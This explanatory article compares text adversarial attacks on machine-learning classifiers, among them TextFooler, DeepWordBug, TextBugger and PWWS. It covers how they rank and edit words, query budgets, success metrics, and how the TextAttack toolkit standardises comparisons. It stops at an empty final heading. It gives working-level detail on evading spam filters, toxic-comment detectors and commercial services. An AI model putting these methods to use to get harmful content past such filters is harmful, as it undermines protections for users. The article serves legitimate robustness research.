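# Comparing text adversarial attacks fairly: toolkits, matched budgets, and visible and invisible changes

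## What a text attack is and what a comparison of attacks measures

A text adversarial attack is a procedure that edits a piece of writing until a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while its meaning to a human reader should stay the same. Researchers use such attacks to test spam filters, sentiment classifiers and other programs that sort text. A new attack usually comes with a published success rate, but readers can rarely use these rates to rank attacks. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) gave the basic reason in *TextAttack*, which introduced a widely used open-source toolkit for running these attacks. They noted that researchers often tested their attacks on different texts and different models.

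A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. A sentiment classifier, for instance, labels a film review positive or negative, usually with a confidence score. The model under attack is called the victim model. In an example from the TextAttack paper, the victim was a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", and the classifier then labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

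The second sentence is an adversarial example, a changed input that makes a model err although the correct answer should be the same as before. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, including one written from scratch. The narrower sense is the useful one for text attacks, but most of the difficulty comes from its requirement that the correct answer stay the same. "Dreadful performance by the actor" would also flip the label, but it would not be an adversarial example because the new label would be correct.

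### Why images have a common budget and text has none

A small change is easy to define for images. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change every number slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, the equivalent of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and changed the label that an image classifier gave it. They explain this with a model that multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the total, shifts the total by εmn. A picture has so many pixels that the total shift can be large while each change stays too small to see.

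That ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change an attack may make. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for image models, set it at 8/255 per pixel value for one family of small pictures and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs. It took these limits from earlier work, which chose them to keep the true label unchanged. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) still calls 8/255 the most commonly used setting.

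A shared budget allows a fair comparison of two attacks. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) tested two on a classifier of handwritten digits that was 98.63% accurate on unchanged images. Goodfellow's method took a single step, and projected gradient descent took 20 smaller steps within the same budget. At a budget of 0.02, the classifier's accuracy was 97.67% under Goodfellow's method and 97.58% under projected gradient descent. It fell to 60.20% and 32.47% at 0.15, and to 1.72% and 0.41% at 0.30. The two attacks look about equally strong at the smallest and largest of these budgets but not at 0.15, so even a comparison with matched budgets has to state the budget.

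The image budget is partly a convention. Gilmer and colleagues noted in 2018 that the changes in more recent image work were usually large enough to see. The budget is useful for comparing attacks because everyone can hold the same number fixed.

Text has no equivalent, because an attacker can replace a word or leave it alone but cannot move "perfect" by 0.007 towards "spotless". Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. Characters that do not show on a screen are a partial exception. Counting the edits does not solve the problem either. In the actor sentence, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" or "dreadful" changes one word of five, even though "dreadful" reverses the meaning.

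Researchers use two different ideas of closeness instead of the missing number. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page (NLP is natural language processing), sorts attacks by them. Some attacks aim for visual similarity, so the new text looks almost like the original, perhaps with a typo or two. Others aim for semantic similarity, so the new text is a paraphrase. DeepWordBug belongs to the first group and PWWS to the second, while TextBugger mixes both kinds of edit. A comparison of the three therefore involves attacks with different standards of closeness.

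### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues put both kinds of attack into one formal statement. Let F be the victim model and x a text that F classifies correctly. The attack looks for a changed text x' such that

G(F, x') is true, and C₁(x, x'), C₂(x, x'), …, Cₙ(x, x') are all true.

G is the goal function, which tests whether the attack has achieved its aim. If y is the correct label, an untargeted attack succeeds when F(x') ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds only when F(x') equals a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Each C is a constraint, a test that the changed text must pass.

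The statement defines success but not how to achieve it. To achieve it, an attack needs two more parts, a transformation that proposes edits and a search method that chooses among them. TextFooler shows how the four parts fit together.

| Part | What it settles | In TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | When the attack has succeeded | The classifier gives any wrong label |
| Constraints | Which changed texts count as allowed | The old and new word must be close in meaning and share a part of speech, and the two whole texts must score as similar |
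| Transformation | Which edits the attack can propose | Replace a word with a near neighbour in a table of word vectors that places synonyms close together |
| Search method | Which edits the attack tries, and in what order | Rank the words by importance, then replace them one at a time |

On the actor sentence, the attack works roughly as follows. It removes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's score changes, which gives a word importance ranking. It then takes the top-ranked word, collects candidate synonyms and discards those that fail a constraint. It substitutes each remaining synonym into the sentence and submits the result to the classifier. If one version flips the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, it keeps the version that most weakened the original prediction and moves to the next word in the ranking.

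The transformation and the constraints determine the search space, which is the set of all changed texts the attack could return. Even a 20-word review with ten candidate replacements for each word has 11²⁰ possible texts, or about 7 × 10²⁰, before the constraints remove any. No search method can try them all, so each tries only some, and two methods can return different results from the same space.

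Edits chosen without a search may have very little effect. Hummel and colleagues also applied a fixed series of changes to a small set of spam messages, without adapting them to the classifier's responses. The changes were character swaps such as "netw0rk cust0mer", extra spaces, and a friendly closing phrase. The spam scores mostly moved a little, and no message passed as legitimate. This is weak evidence that the filter is robust, because nobody had searched for edits that would work.

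Constraints vary even more than search methods do. Morris and colleagues group them into four kinds and illustrate each with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks a constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks a constraint on grammar. A version full of stray letters and digits breaks a constraint on overlap, which measures how many characters the two texts share. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but breaks the non-suspicion constraint, because a reader may suspect tampering.

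Which of these should apply depends on the situation the attack represents. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match and alters the video to get past an automatic copyright check. Viewers can see the alterations but do not mind. Morris and colleagues make the same point about readers of an illegally shared PDF. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker has less freedom, because the paper still has to read as correct English.

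### What the attacker can learn from the model

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as a precondition for any test, because a claim of robustness cannot be disproved without one. For text attacks, the attacker's knowledge is usually described by three levels of access, which *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) calls white-box, soft-label and hard-label.

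- With white-box access the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error would respond to a change in each part of the input. HotFlip, as *destroR* (2025) describes it, uses gradients to choose the character or word swaps that raise the error most.
- With soft-label access the attacker sees only the model's outputs, including a confidence score for each class. *RTD-Guard* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial texts, assumes an attacker of this kind running TextFooler or PWWS.
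- With hard-label access the attacker sees only the winning label.

The attacker's level of access determines which search methods are possible. The word importance ranking described above needs scores, because removing one word often changes the score without changing the label. According to Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, an attacker who sees only labels usually starts by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms until the label flips, then improves the result, partly by putting original words back.

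Each text that an attacker submits to the model is a query. Guo and colleagues note that most commercial services return no confidence scores, that queries cost money, and that submitting many near-identical texts may expose the attacker. Recent work on label-only attacks therefore tends to state a query budget, the maximum number of queries allowed for each original text. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports results at six budgets between 50 and 500.

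An attack with less access to the model can still succeed more often. Guo and colleagues attacked BERT on short film reviews with at most 50 queries per text. TextBugger and TextFooler, which use the model's scores, succeeded on 32.57% and 13.69% of the texts. Five label-only attacks, which had the same success rate because they shared an opening procedure, succeeded on 90.66%. But four of those five changed between 21% and 31% of the words on average, and the fifth, Guo and colleagues' own method, changed 14%, compared with 10% for TextBugger and 11% for TextFooler. Much of the label-only attacks' lead probably comes from their opening procedure, which rewrites more of the text.

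### Success rate and after-attack accuracy

Two figures summarise most experiments. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the victim still classifies correctly after all successful changes are applied.

Take 1,000 texts, of which the victim classifies 900 correctly. The attack skips the 100 that are already wrong and flips 720 of the rest. Its success rate is 720/900, or 80%. The victim still gets 180 of the 1,000 right, so after-attack accuracy is 18%. When both figures come from the same texts, one formula connects them:

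after-attack accuracy = original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Here that is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

The TextAttack documentation reports a real run of the same kind, using DeepWordBug to attack an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. The model misclassified 43 of 200 film-review sentences before the attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of the other 157, a success rate of 81.5%, and left an after-attack accuracy of 29/200, or 14.5%. The successful attacks changed 15.5% of the words and used 32.7 queries on average. Any success rate should be reported with these last two figures, which measure how much the attack changed the text and how much searching it did.

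The two measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose a second attack succeeds 75% of the time on a victim that starts at only 70% accuracy. Its success rate is lower than the first attack's 80%, but it leaves its victim with 17.5% accuracy instead of 18% because that victim was less accurate to begin with.

Papers also differ over which texts to count. Carlini and colleagues observe that many require the model to classify the original input correctly, while some accept any change of prediction. In the example above, dividing the 720 flips by all 1,000 texts would lower the success rate from 80% to 72%. Also counting the 100 initial errors as successes would raise it to 82%. If any change of prediction counts, an attack on a two-class model can succeed by correcting the model's mistake.

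After-attack accuracy is also an upper limit on robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define for images as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, so an attack can only show that it is no higher than a certain value. The same is true for text. The 180 surviving texts withstood one search, but a better search of the same space might have changed the model's prediction on some of them.

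### Where a higher success rate can come from

An attack can have a higher success rate because it searches better, has looser rules, makes more queries, or targets a victim model that is easier to fool. The success rate alone does not distinguish between these causes.

TextFooler's history shows how the effect of an attack's search method can be confused with the effect of its constraints. TextFooler's creators reported a higher success rate than that of an earlier attack built on a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and recombines the best. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under identical constraints, the genetic algorithm did better, so TextFooler's advantage had come from its more lenient constraints. On film reviews, stricter constraints on meaning and grammar cut TextFooler's success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%. Under those stricter constraints,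 switching to the genetic algorithm raised the success rate only to 12.0% and increased the average number of queries per text from 27 to about 4,432.

Unequal rules are still common. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defence against TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS with TextAttack's default settings, which give each attack a different set of constraints.

Changing only the number of queries can reverse a ranking of attacks. In Guo and colleagues' tests on BERT, TextBugger led TextFooler by 32.57% to 13.69% at 50 queries per film review and by 58.92% to 51.87% at 100. At 150 queries, TextFooler led by 73.24% to 63.28%.

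The victim model matters at least as much. With at most 200 queries per text on Yelp reviews, the label-only attacks in the same study succeeded on 97.13% of texts against BERT and on 50.74% against a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two models of the same design can also differ widely. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues attacked an LSTM with DeepWordBug after ordinary training and measured an after-attack accuracy of 23.46%. After 75 rounds of training that included DeepWordBug's adversarial examples, the same kind of model had an after-attack accuracy of 44.74%, but its accuracy on unchanged text had fallen from 77.30% to 73.16%.

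## How DeepWordBug, TextBugger and PWWS change a text

Like TextFooler, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and PWWS rank the words by importance and edit the top-ranked ones first. All three use the model's confidence scores, so they need soft-label access. TextBugger also has a white-box version. The three attacks differ in how they rank words, which edits they make and when they stop.

The examples below use the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" to show these differences. Their edits and scores are invented for illustration, except the victim's starting score of 0.99 for "positive", which comes from the BERT example above.

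### DeepWordBug

*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells the words that matter most. A model that reads whole words has a fixed dictionary and treats everything outside it as the same "unknown" word. One wrong letter usually turns a known word into an unknown one, while a person can still tell what the writer meant.

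DeepWordBug first scores every word for importance, and Gao and colleagues tried four ways to do this. In the formulas, the text has n words, x₁ to xₙ, and F is the victim model's score for its original prediction.

| Score | Formula for word i | Illustration for "Perfect" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-one | F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ) | 0.99 − 0.55 = 0.44 |
| Temporal head | F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) | 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 |
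| Temporal tail | F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ) | 0.99 − 0.58 = 0.41 |
| Combined | head + λ × tail | 0.45 + 0.41 = 0.86, with λ = 1 |

The replace-one score compares the full text with a copy in which the word is replaced with an unknown one. The temporal head score uses only the text up to the word and measures how much the word adds to what came before. Because this ignores everything after the word, Gao and colleagues added the temporal tail score, which measures how much the word adds to the text that follows. The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score. All four scores rank "Perfect" far above the other words in this illustration.

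The attack then misspells words in order of importance, with one of four edits:

- Swap two neighbouring letters: "Pefrect".
- Substitute a random letter: "Perfoct".
- Delete a letter: "Perfct".
- Insert a letter: "Perfeact".

A swap adds 2 to the edit distance, and each of the other edits adds 1. In the main experiments, the limit was an edit distance of 30 per text.

The published algorithm keeps editing until it has used up this limit, without checking whether the label has already flipped. With a limit of 1, it might return "Perfoct performance by the actor". With a limit of 30, it would misspell all five words, giving something like "Perfoct perfbrmance bq thm acxor", even if the first typo had fooled the model. This saves queries, because the attack calls the victim model only to rank the words.

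A limit of 30 is also much looser for short texts than for long ones. Against a model that reads words, each substitution changes a different word. Gao and colleagues point out that 30 words are only 16% of an average email in the Enron spam dataset. But an average item in AG's News, a collection of short news texts on four topics, has 40.6 words, so the same limit allows changes to about 74% of its words. One of the altered emails from Gao and colleagues contains the phrase "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve", which a reader is unlikely to mistake for ordinary typing.

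Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets of news, reviews, encyclopedia entries, questions and emails. The two victim models were an LSTM that reads words and a convolutional neural network (CNN) that looks for patterns in short stretches of characters. They compared their scoring rules with two baselines, one that picked words or characters at random and one that picked them by gradient. Every method used the same kind of edit, so the comparison isolates the choice of what to edit. The table gives the average fall in accuracy over the eight datasets, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

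| Method of choosing what to edit | Word LSTM | Character CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Gradient | 16.46% | 22.06% |
| Temporal head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Replace-one | 63.02% | 48.58% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |
| Temporal tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |

The ranking matters, since random misspellings did little damage at the same edit distance. The size of the advantage over gradients on the LSTM is less certain, because the paper's figures for AG's News are inconsistent. It lists an accuracy of 48.5% under the gradient method beside a fall of 10.13%, but a drop from 90.5% to 48.5% is a relative fall of 46%. If the accuracy is right, the gradient method's average fall should be about 21%, which is still far below that of the best scoring rules.

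Later papers often quote DeepWordBug's main results, a 68% decrease for the LSTM and a 48% decrease for the CNN. These are relative decreases, not percentage points. The LSTM result came from the temporal tail score and the CNN result from the replace-one score, and no single version of the attack achieved both.

The headline result also differs between versions of the paper. In a shorter workshop paper, Gao and colleagues reported that accuracy fell from 99% to 40% on Enron emails and from 87% to 26% on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. OpenAttack, another attack toolkit, uses the name DeepWordBug for different software, which by default uses look-alike characters and changes at most five words.

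### TextBugger

TextBugger can misspell a word or replace it with a different one. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, aimed it at commercial services as well as at models they had trained themselves. The version for services that return only scores works in four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences and submit each one separately. Discard any sentence whose own label differs from the label of the whole text, and rank the rest by their score for that label.
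2. Take the top sentence and remove each word in turn. A word's importance is the resulting fall in the score, F(w₁ … wₘ) − F(w₁ … wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁ … wₘ), where F is the score for the correct label.
3. Take the most important word, generate five altered versions, called "bugs", and submit a text with each. Keep the one that lowers the score most.
4. Check how close the new text is to the original, using a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector. If the similarity is 0.8 or lower, give up. If it is higher and the label has flipped, return the text. Otherwise, continue with the next word.

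With white-box access, the attack uses gradients instead of the first two steps. It computes how sensitive the score is to each word and ranks the words by that sensitivity.

Four of the five bugs change characters, and the fifth changes the whole word.

| Bug | Rule | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside a word of fewer than six letters | Not allowed for "Perfect"; "actor" could become "ac tor" |
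| Delete | Remove a letter other than the first or last | "Perfct" |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring inner letters in a word of more than four letters | "Pefrect" |
| Substitute-C | Use a look-alike character or a neighbouring key | "Perfevt" |
| Substitute-W | Use one of the word's five nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors | "Flawless" |

The length rule for inserted spaces is meant to stop long words from splitting into two real ones. Li and colleagues apply it inconsistently, since their examples include "f oolish".

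The example text has only one sentence, so TextBugger ranks the words directly and puts "Perfect" first. Suppose the victim model takes whole words as input and none of the three misspellings is in its dictionary. Each misspelling then lowers the score to 0.55, while "Flawless" lowers it only to 0.97. TextBugger keeps one of the misspellings, say "Perfct". If the similarity is still above 0.8, it moves on to "performance", and "perf0rmance" might lower the score to 0.46. The model now classifies "Perfct perf0rmance by the actor" as negative, and the attack stops.

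TextBugger chooses the bug only by its effect on the score and checks similarity afterwards. If "Perfct" had lowered the similarity to 0.8, the attack would have failed on this text without going back to try "Flawless".

TextBugger edits both characters and whole words, so it is neither a purely character-level nor a purely word-level attack. The mix of edits varied with the model being attacked. On film reviews, inserted spaces were the most common edit against Microsoft's and Amazon's services, while character substitutions were the most common against IBM's service and fastText, a classifier from Facebook. Whole-word replacements were less frequent. Li and colleagues counted a change from "no" to "No" as a word replacement, though most readers probably wouldn't.

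In the white-box tests on IMDB, TextBugger succeeded on 95.2% of reviews against logistic regression (a simple linear classifier), 90.5% against a CNN and 86.7% against an LSTM. It changed 4.2% to 6.9% of the words on average. Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded at most 2.7% of the time. Earlier work had adapted two image attacks to text by moving each word's vector and then taking the nearest real word. These attacks succeeded 23.9% to 41.1% of the time.

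Li and colleagues tested attacks without access to the model on ten sentiment services or models and five toxic-comment detectors, with DeepWordBug as the baseline. In the selected results below, DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case.

| Victim and data | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AWS, IMDB | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
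| Microsoft Azure, IMDB | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson, IMDB | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Google Cloud, IMDB | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Google Perspective, toxic comments | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| Aylien, toxic comments | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

TextBugger had the higher success rate in all 25 comparisons, counting a second set of shorter film reviews. This is good evidence that it was the stronger attack under these settings. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage to how it chooses edits. DeepWordBug picks a misspelling at random, while TextBugger tests five edits and keeps the best. But TextBugger also had types of edit that DeepWordBug lacked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of choosing edits better from the effect of having more types to choose from.

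The percentages of changed words are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues had DeepWordBug change a fixed 10% of words, whereas TextBugger stopped as soon as the label flipped, so TextBugger's lower percentages don't show how many changes DeepWordBug needed. TextBugger could also change well over 10% of words, as it did against Aylien's detector, because its only limit was the minimum required similarity to the original text. Li and colleagues reported running time instead of the number of queries. An attack on Amazon's service took 4.61 seconds per review with TextBugger and 43.98 with DeepWordBug, but running time also depends on the software and the network.

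### PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that avoids misspellings because a spell checker could remove them. PWWS replaces words only with correctly spelled synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words and their meanings.

PWWS also considers replacing a named entity, such as a person, place or organisation, with the most frequent entity of the same type in texts from other classes. A place name in a business story might be replaced by one that is common in sports stories. For this, the attacker needs a collection of labelled texts as well as access to the model's scores. TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves out the entity swap for that reason, according to the toolkit's *Attack Recipes API*.

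PWWS calculates two quantities for each word. The first is the greatest damage that any candidate can do. Let P(y | x) be the victim's probability for the correct label y, and let x′ᵢ be the text with word i replaced by one of its candidates. The best candidate is the one with the largest fall in probability:

ΔPᵢ* = max [P(y | x) − P(y | x′ᵢ)], over all candidates for word i

The second quantity is the word's saliency, the fall in probability when the word becomes unknown:

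Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with word i unknown)

This is the same measurement as DeepWordBug's replace-one score. PWWS turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1 and multiplies each weight by the damage:

Hᵢ = [e^Sᵢ / (e^S₁ + … + e^Sₙ)] × ΔPᵢ*

It then replaces words in descending order of H and checks the label after each replacement. Suppose that "by" and "the" in the example sentence have no synonyms and zero saliency, and that the other words have the following values.

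| Word | Best candidate | Damage ΔP* | Saliency S | Weight | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Consummate | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.278 | 0.081 |
| performance | execution | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.184 | 0.072 |
| actor | player | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.181 | 0.007 |

PWWS replaces "Perfect" first because the weight ranks it above "performance", even though replacing "performance" does more damage. This gives "Consummate performance by the actor". If the victim still labels this positive, PWWS also replaces "performance", giving "Consummate execution by the actor". The attack stops if that flips the label.

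Saliency has a limited effect on the order. The weights of two words differ by a factor of e^(Sᵢ − Sⱼ). Both saliencies are drops from the same original probability, so they differ by at most 1, and the factor is at most e, or about 2.7. If one candidate lowers the probability three times as much as another, it always ranks ahead of the other.

PWWS does not limit the number of replacements or require a minimum similarity to the original text. It relies on WordNet to preserve the meaning, but WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so a replacement may not fit the context. For example, PWWS could replace "performance" with "execution", which a reader might take to mean a killing.

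The entity swap carries a greater risk, as an example from Ren and colleagues shows. A reviewer wrote "i gave this movie 1/10", and PWWS replaced the rating with "7". The classifier's label for the review changed from negative to positive, with 89.77% confidence. Since 7 is not a synonym of 1/10, the replacement probably came from the entity rule. The rest of the review is still hostile, but the edit altered the clearest evidence for the correct label, so this is a doubtful adversarial example.

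Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB, AG's News and Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics. All their baselines used WordNet. One chose words and synonyms at random. Two others chose synonyms exactly as PWWS does, but one replaced words in reading order and the other in order of saliency alone. A gradient baseline did worse than these two throughout. The table gives the attacked models' accuracy before and after each attack.

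| Data and victim | Original | Random | Reading order | Saliency order | PWWS | Words replaced by PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 86.55% | 45.36% | 10.00% | 9.64% | 5.50% | 3.81% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.86% | 37.79% | 3.57% | 3.93% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| AG's News, character CNN | 89.70% | 67.80% | 58.50% | 62.45% | 56.30% | 18.93% |
| AG's News, word CNN | 90.56% | 74.13% | 60.70% | 59.70% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
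| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 74.50% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 53.00% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 96.01% | 82.09% | 69.15% | 66.67% | 57.71% | 25.43% |

PWWS and two of its baselines differ only in the order in which they replace words, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing TextBugger with DeepWordBug. PWWS's order helped everywhere, but by varying amounts. Against the LSTM on IMDB, replacing words in reading order cut accuracy to 3.57%, and PWWS lowered it by only another 1.57 points. Against the CNN on the same reviews, PWWS mainly reduced the number of edits, replacing 3.81% of the words compared with 15.06% in reading order.

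The results also depend heavily on the task. PWWS nearly always fooled the film-review classifiers but left more than half of the news and question texts correctly classified, even though it replaced far more words in them. Ren and colleagues did not run DeepWordBug, arguing that spell checking defeats it, so their paper does not directly compare the two attacks.

### Three other attacks in later comparisons

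Researchers often test these three attacks alongside TextFooler, BERT-Attack and a genetic attack. The genetic attack, from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), keeps a population of 60 texts and runs for up to 20 rounds. Researchers still use this kind of search, for example in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026).

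*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, which considers up to 50 synonyms for each important word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents BERT-Attack, which instead uses an ordinary BERT model to generate replacement words that fit the context, then uses those words to attack a BERT model trained for the task.

### Why the original results do not line up

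An LSTM trained on IMDB reviews is the closest these attacks have to a common test. TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of reviews, the genetic attack on 97.0% and white-box TextBugger on 86.7%. The success rate for PWWS, calculated from its accuracy figures, works out to about 97.6%. The test conditions differ too much to rank the attacks by these numbers.

Jin and colleagues put three of the figures in one table, which they described as a comparison on the same target model and dataset. Their figures for TextBugger, 86.7% success with 6.9% of words changed, are identical to those in the TextBugger paper's white-box test, and their figures for the genetic attack match the original publication. The table therefore appears to combine results from a new experiment with results copied from older papers.

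Those experiments had different rules. TextBugger had full access to the LSTM it attacked, while TextFooler had access only to its model's scores. Alzantot and colleagues shortened reviews to 100 words and counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 20% of the words. TextFooler had no such cap, and its reviews averaged 215 words, which gave it more places to look for a weak point. Some of TextFooler's lead may come from a better method, but we can't tell how much from copied figures.

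Using the same dataset does not guarantee the same test either. Gao et al. and Ren et al. both attacked LSTMs on Yahoo! Answers, with ten topics and 1.4 million training texts. Before any attack, Gao et al.'s LSTM was 73.4% accurate and Ren et al.'s was 92.00% accurate, so the models or the test texts must have differed. Gao et al. also report an average length of 40.6 words for AG's News items, while Ren et al. report 278.6, which is probably a count of characters.

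The original experiments of all six attacks differed in at least one of the conditions below, and usually in several.

| Attack | Data | Main victims | Baselines | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Seven large text collections and Enron emails | Word LSTM, character CNN | Random and gradient choice of words or characters | Edit distance of 30 |
| TextBugger | IMDB, short film reviews, toxic comments | Logistic regression, CNN, LSTM, online services | Random edits, two adapted image attacks, DeepWordBug | Similarity above 0.8 |
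| PWWS | IMDB, AG's News, Yahoo! Answers | Word and character CNNs, LSTMs | Random, gradient, reading order, saliency order | No numerical limit |
| Genetic attack | IMDB, sentence pairs | LSTM, a simpler neural network | A greedy version of the same attack | 20% of words for IMDB, 25% for sentence pairs |
| TextFooler | Five sets of news and reviews, two of sentence pairs | CNN, LSTM, BERT | Published figures for earlier attacks | Similarity thresholds for words and whole texts |
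| BERT-Attack | Four sets of news and reviews, two of sentence pairs | BERT | TextFooler, genetic attack | A set share of the most important words and a similarity threshold |

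## What shared toolkits standardise and what they leave unequal

Researchers can rerun attacks in a shared toolkit instead of copying figures from old papers. TextAttack can run every attack on the same victim model and the same texts, which removes two of the largest differences between the original experiments. But the rules on allowed changes still vary from attack to attack, and several of the toolkit's versions differ slightly from the published attacks.

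### What TextAttack makes the same

TextAttack assembles each attack from the four parts introduced earlier. In 2020, Morris and colleagues used these parts to rebuild 16 published attacks as recipes that a user can run with one command. The recipes for DeepWordBug, TextBugger, PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack all use the same greedy search, which ranks the words and edits them in that order, though their ranking rules differ.

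Users can also combine the parts in new ways. An example in TextAttack's documentation pairs WordNet synonyms with a plain greedy search, and allows a maximum edit distance of 12 and changes to at most 75% of the words. Some combinations are impossible because, according to the TextAttack source code, the search that ranks words by importance accepts only transformations that replace or delete words.

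The toolkit came with 82 trained models in 2020, so two attacks can be tested on exactly the same classifier. For any other model, the user writes a "model wrapper", a short piece of code that takes a list of texts and returns the model's predictions. Morris and colleagues explain in a later paper on the toolkit's design that attacks interact only with this wrapper. The model's preprocessing of text is therefore the same for every attack. The toolkit also converts each dataset into pairs of an input and its correct output.

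Text handling is a less obvious source of difference. Older attack programs often split a text into pieces, discarded the original and edited the pieces. This could turn "aren't" into "aren'too", an error unrelated to the attack's method. TextAttack keeps the original text and uses the same routine to split it into words for every attack. Modification rates can't be compared fairly without this shared definition of a word.

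TextAttack also stores the victim model's outputs and reuses them when the search returns to a text it has already tried. Morris and colleagues measured how often this happened in attacks on BERT with 100 film-review sentences. The genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per text, of which 736 were repeats. PSO (particle swarm optimisation), which moves a group of candidate texts through the search space, averaged 3,745 queries per text, of which 3,080 were repeats.

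Reusing stored model answers saves time without changing which adversarial example the attack finds, but it makes "number of queries" ambiguous. The genetic attack requested 1,029 answers per text, of which the model had to compute only about 293. A comparison with a query budget should state whether the budget limits requests or computed answers.

### The rules that the recipes leave unequal

The table lists the constraints in six recipes. The first four have the same limits in the configurations Morris and colleagues printed in 2020 and in the later source code.

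| Recipe | Limit on size | Tests on each new word | Minimum sentence-encoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | None | None | None |
| DeepWordBug | Edit distance of 30 | None | None |
| TextBugger | None | None | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | None | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the old word; same part of speech, or a noun for a verb and vice versa | 0.84 |
| BERT-Attack | 40% of words | None | 0.2 |
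| Genetic attack | 20% of words | Close to the old word in a table of word vectors; plausible in context according to a language model | None |

All six recipes also forbid changing stopwords (very common words such as "the") or changing the same word twice. The stopword rule varies a little, because the TextAttack recipe for TextFooler uses its own list of stopwords, taken from the attack's original code.

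The similarity thresholds use two different scales. If θ is the angle in radians between the vectors that the sentence encoder produces for two texts, then

cosine similarity = cos θ, and angular similarity = 1 − θ/π

TextBugger's threshold of 0.8 is an angular similarity and allows an angle of up to 36°. TextFooler's 0.84 is on the same scale and allows about 29°. BERT-Attack's 0.2 is a cosine similarity and allows about 78°, so it admits many texts that the other two recipes would reject.

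Even the angles are only roughly comparable. TextBugger's recipe compares the whole changed text with the original. TextFooler's recipe compares 15-word stretches of each new version with the version just before it, so small shifts can add up to a large one. It also skips this test for texts of fewer than 15 words, so on "Perfect performance by the actor" it would apply only its word tests.

The recipes also differ in which text they can edit when the victim model classifies pairs of sentences, for example by whether a premise supports a hypothesis. The recipes for TextFooler and the genetic attack can edit only the hypothesis, while those for DeepWordBug, TextBugger and PWWS can edit the premise too.

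TextAttack's documentation presents the toolkit as a standard setting for comparing attacks, but its maintainers also warn, "we don't recommend to directly compare Attack Recipes out of the box." They explain that published attacks used different constraints or thresholds, so a higher success rate may only reflect looser rules. They refer readers to their own experiments with equalised constraints, which the next section covers.

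### What happened when the toolkit reran published attacks

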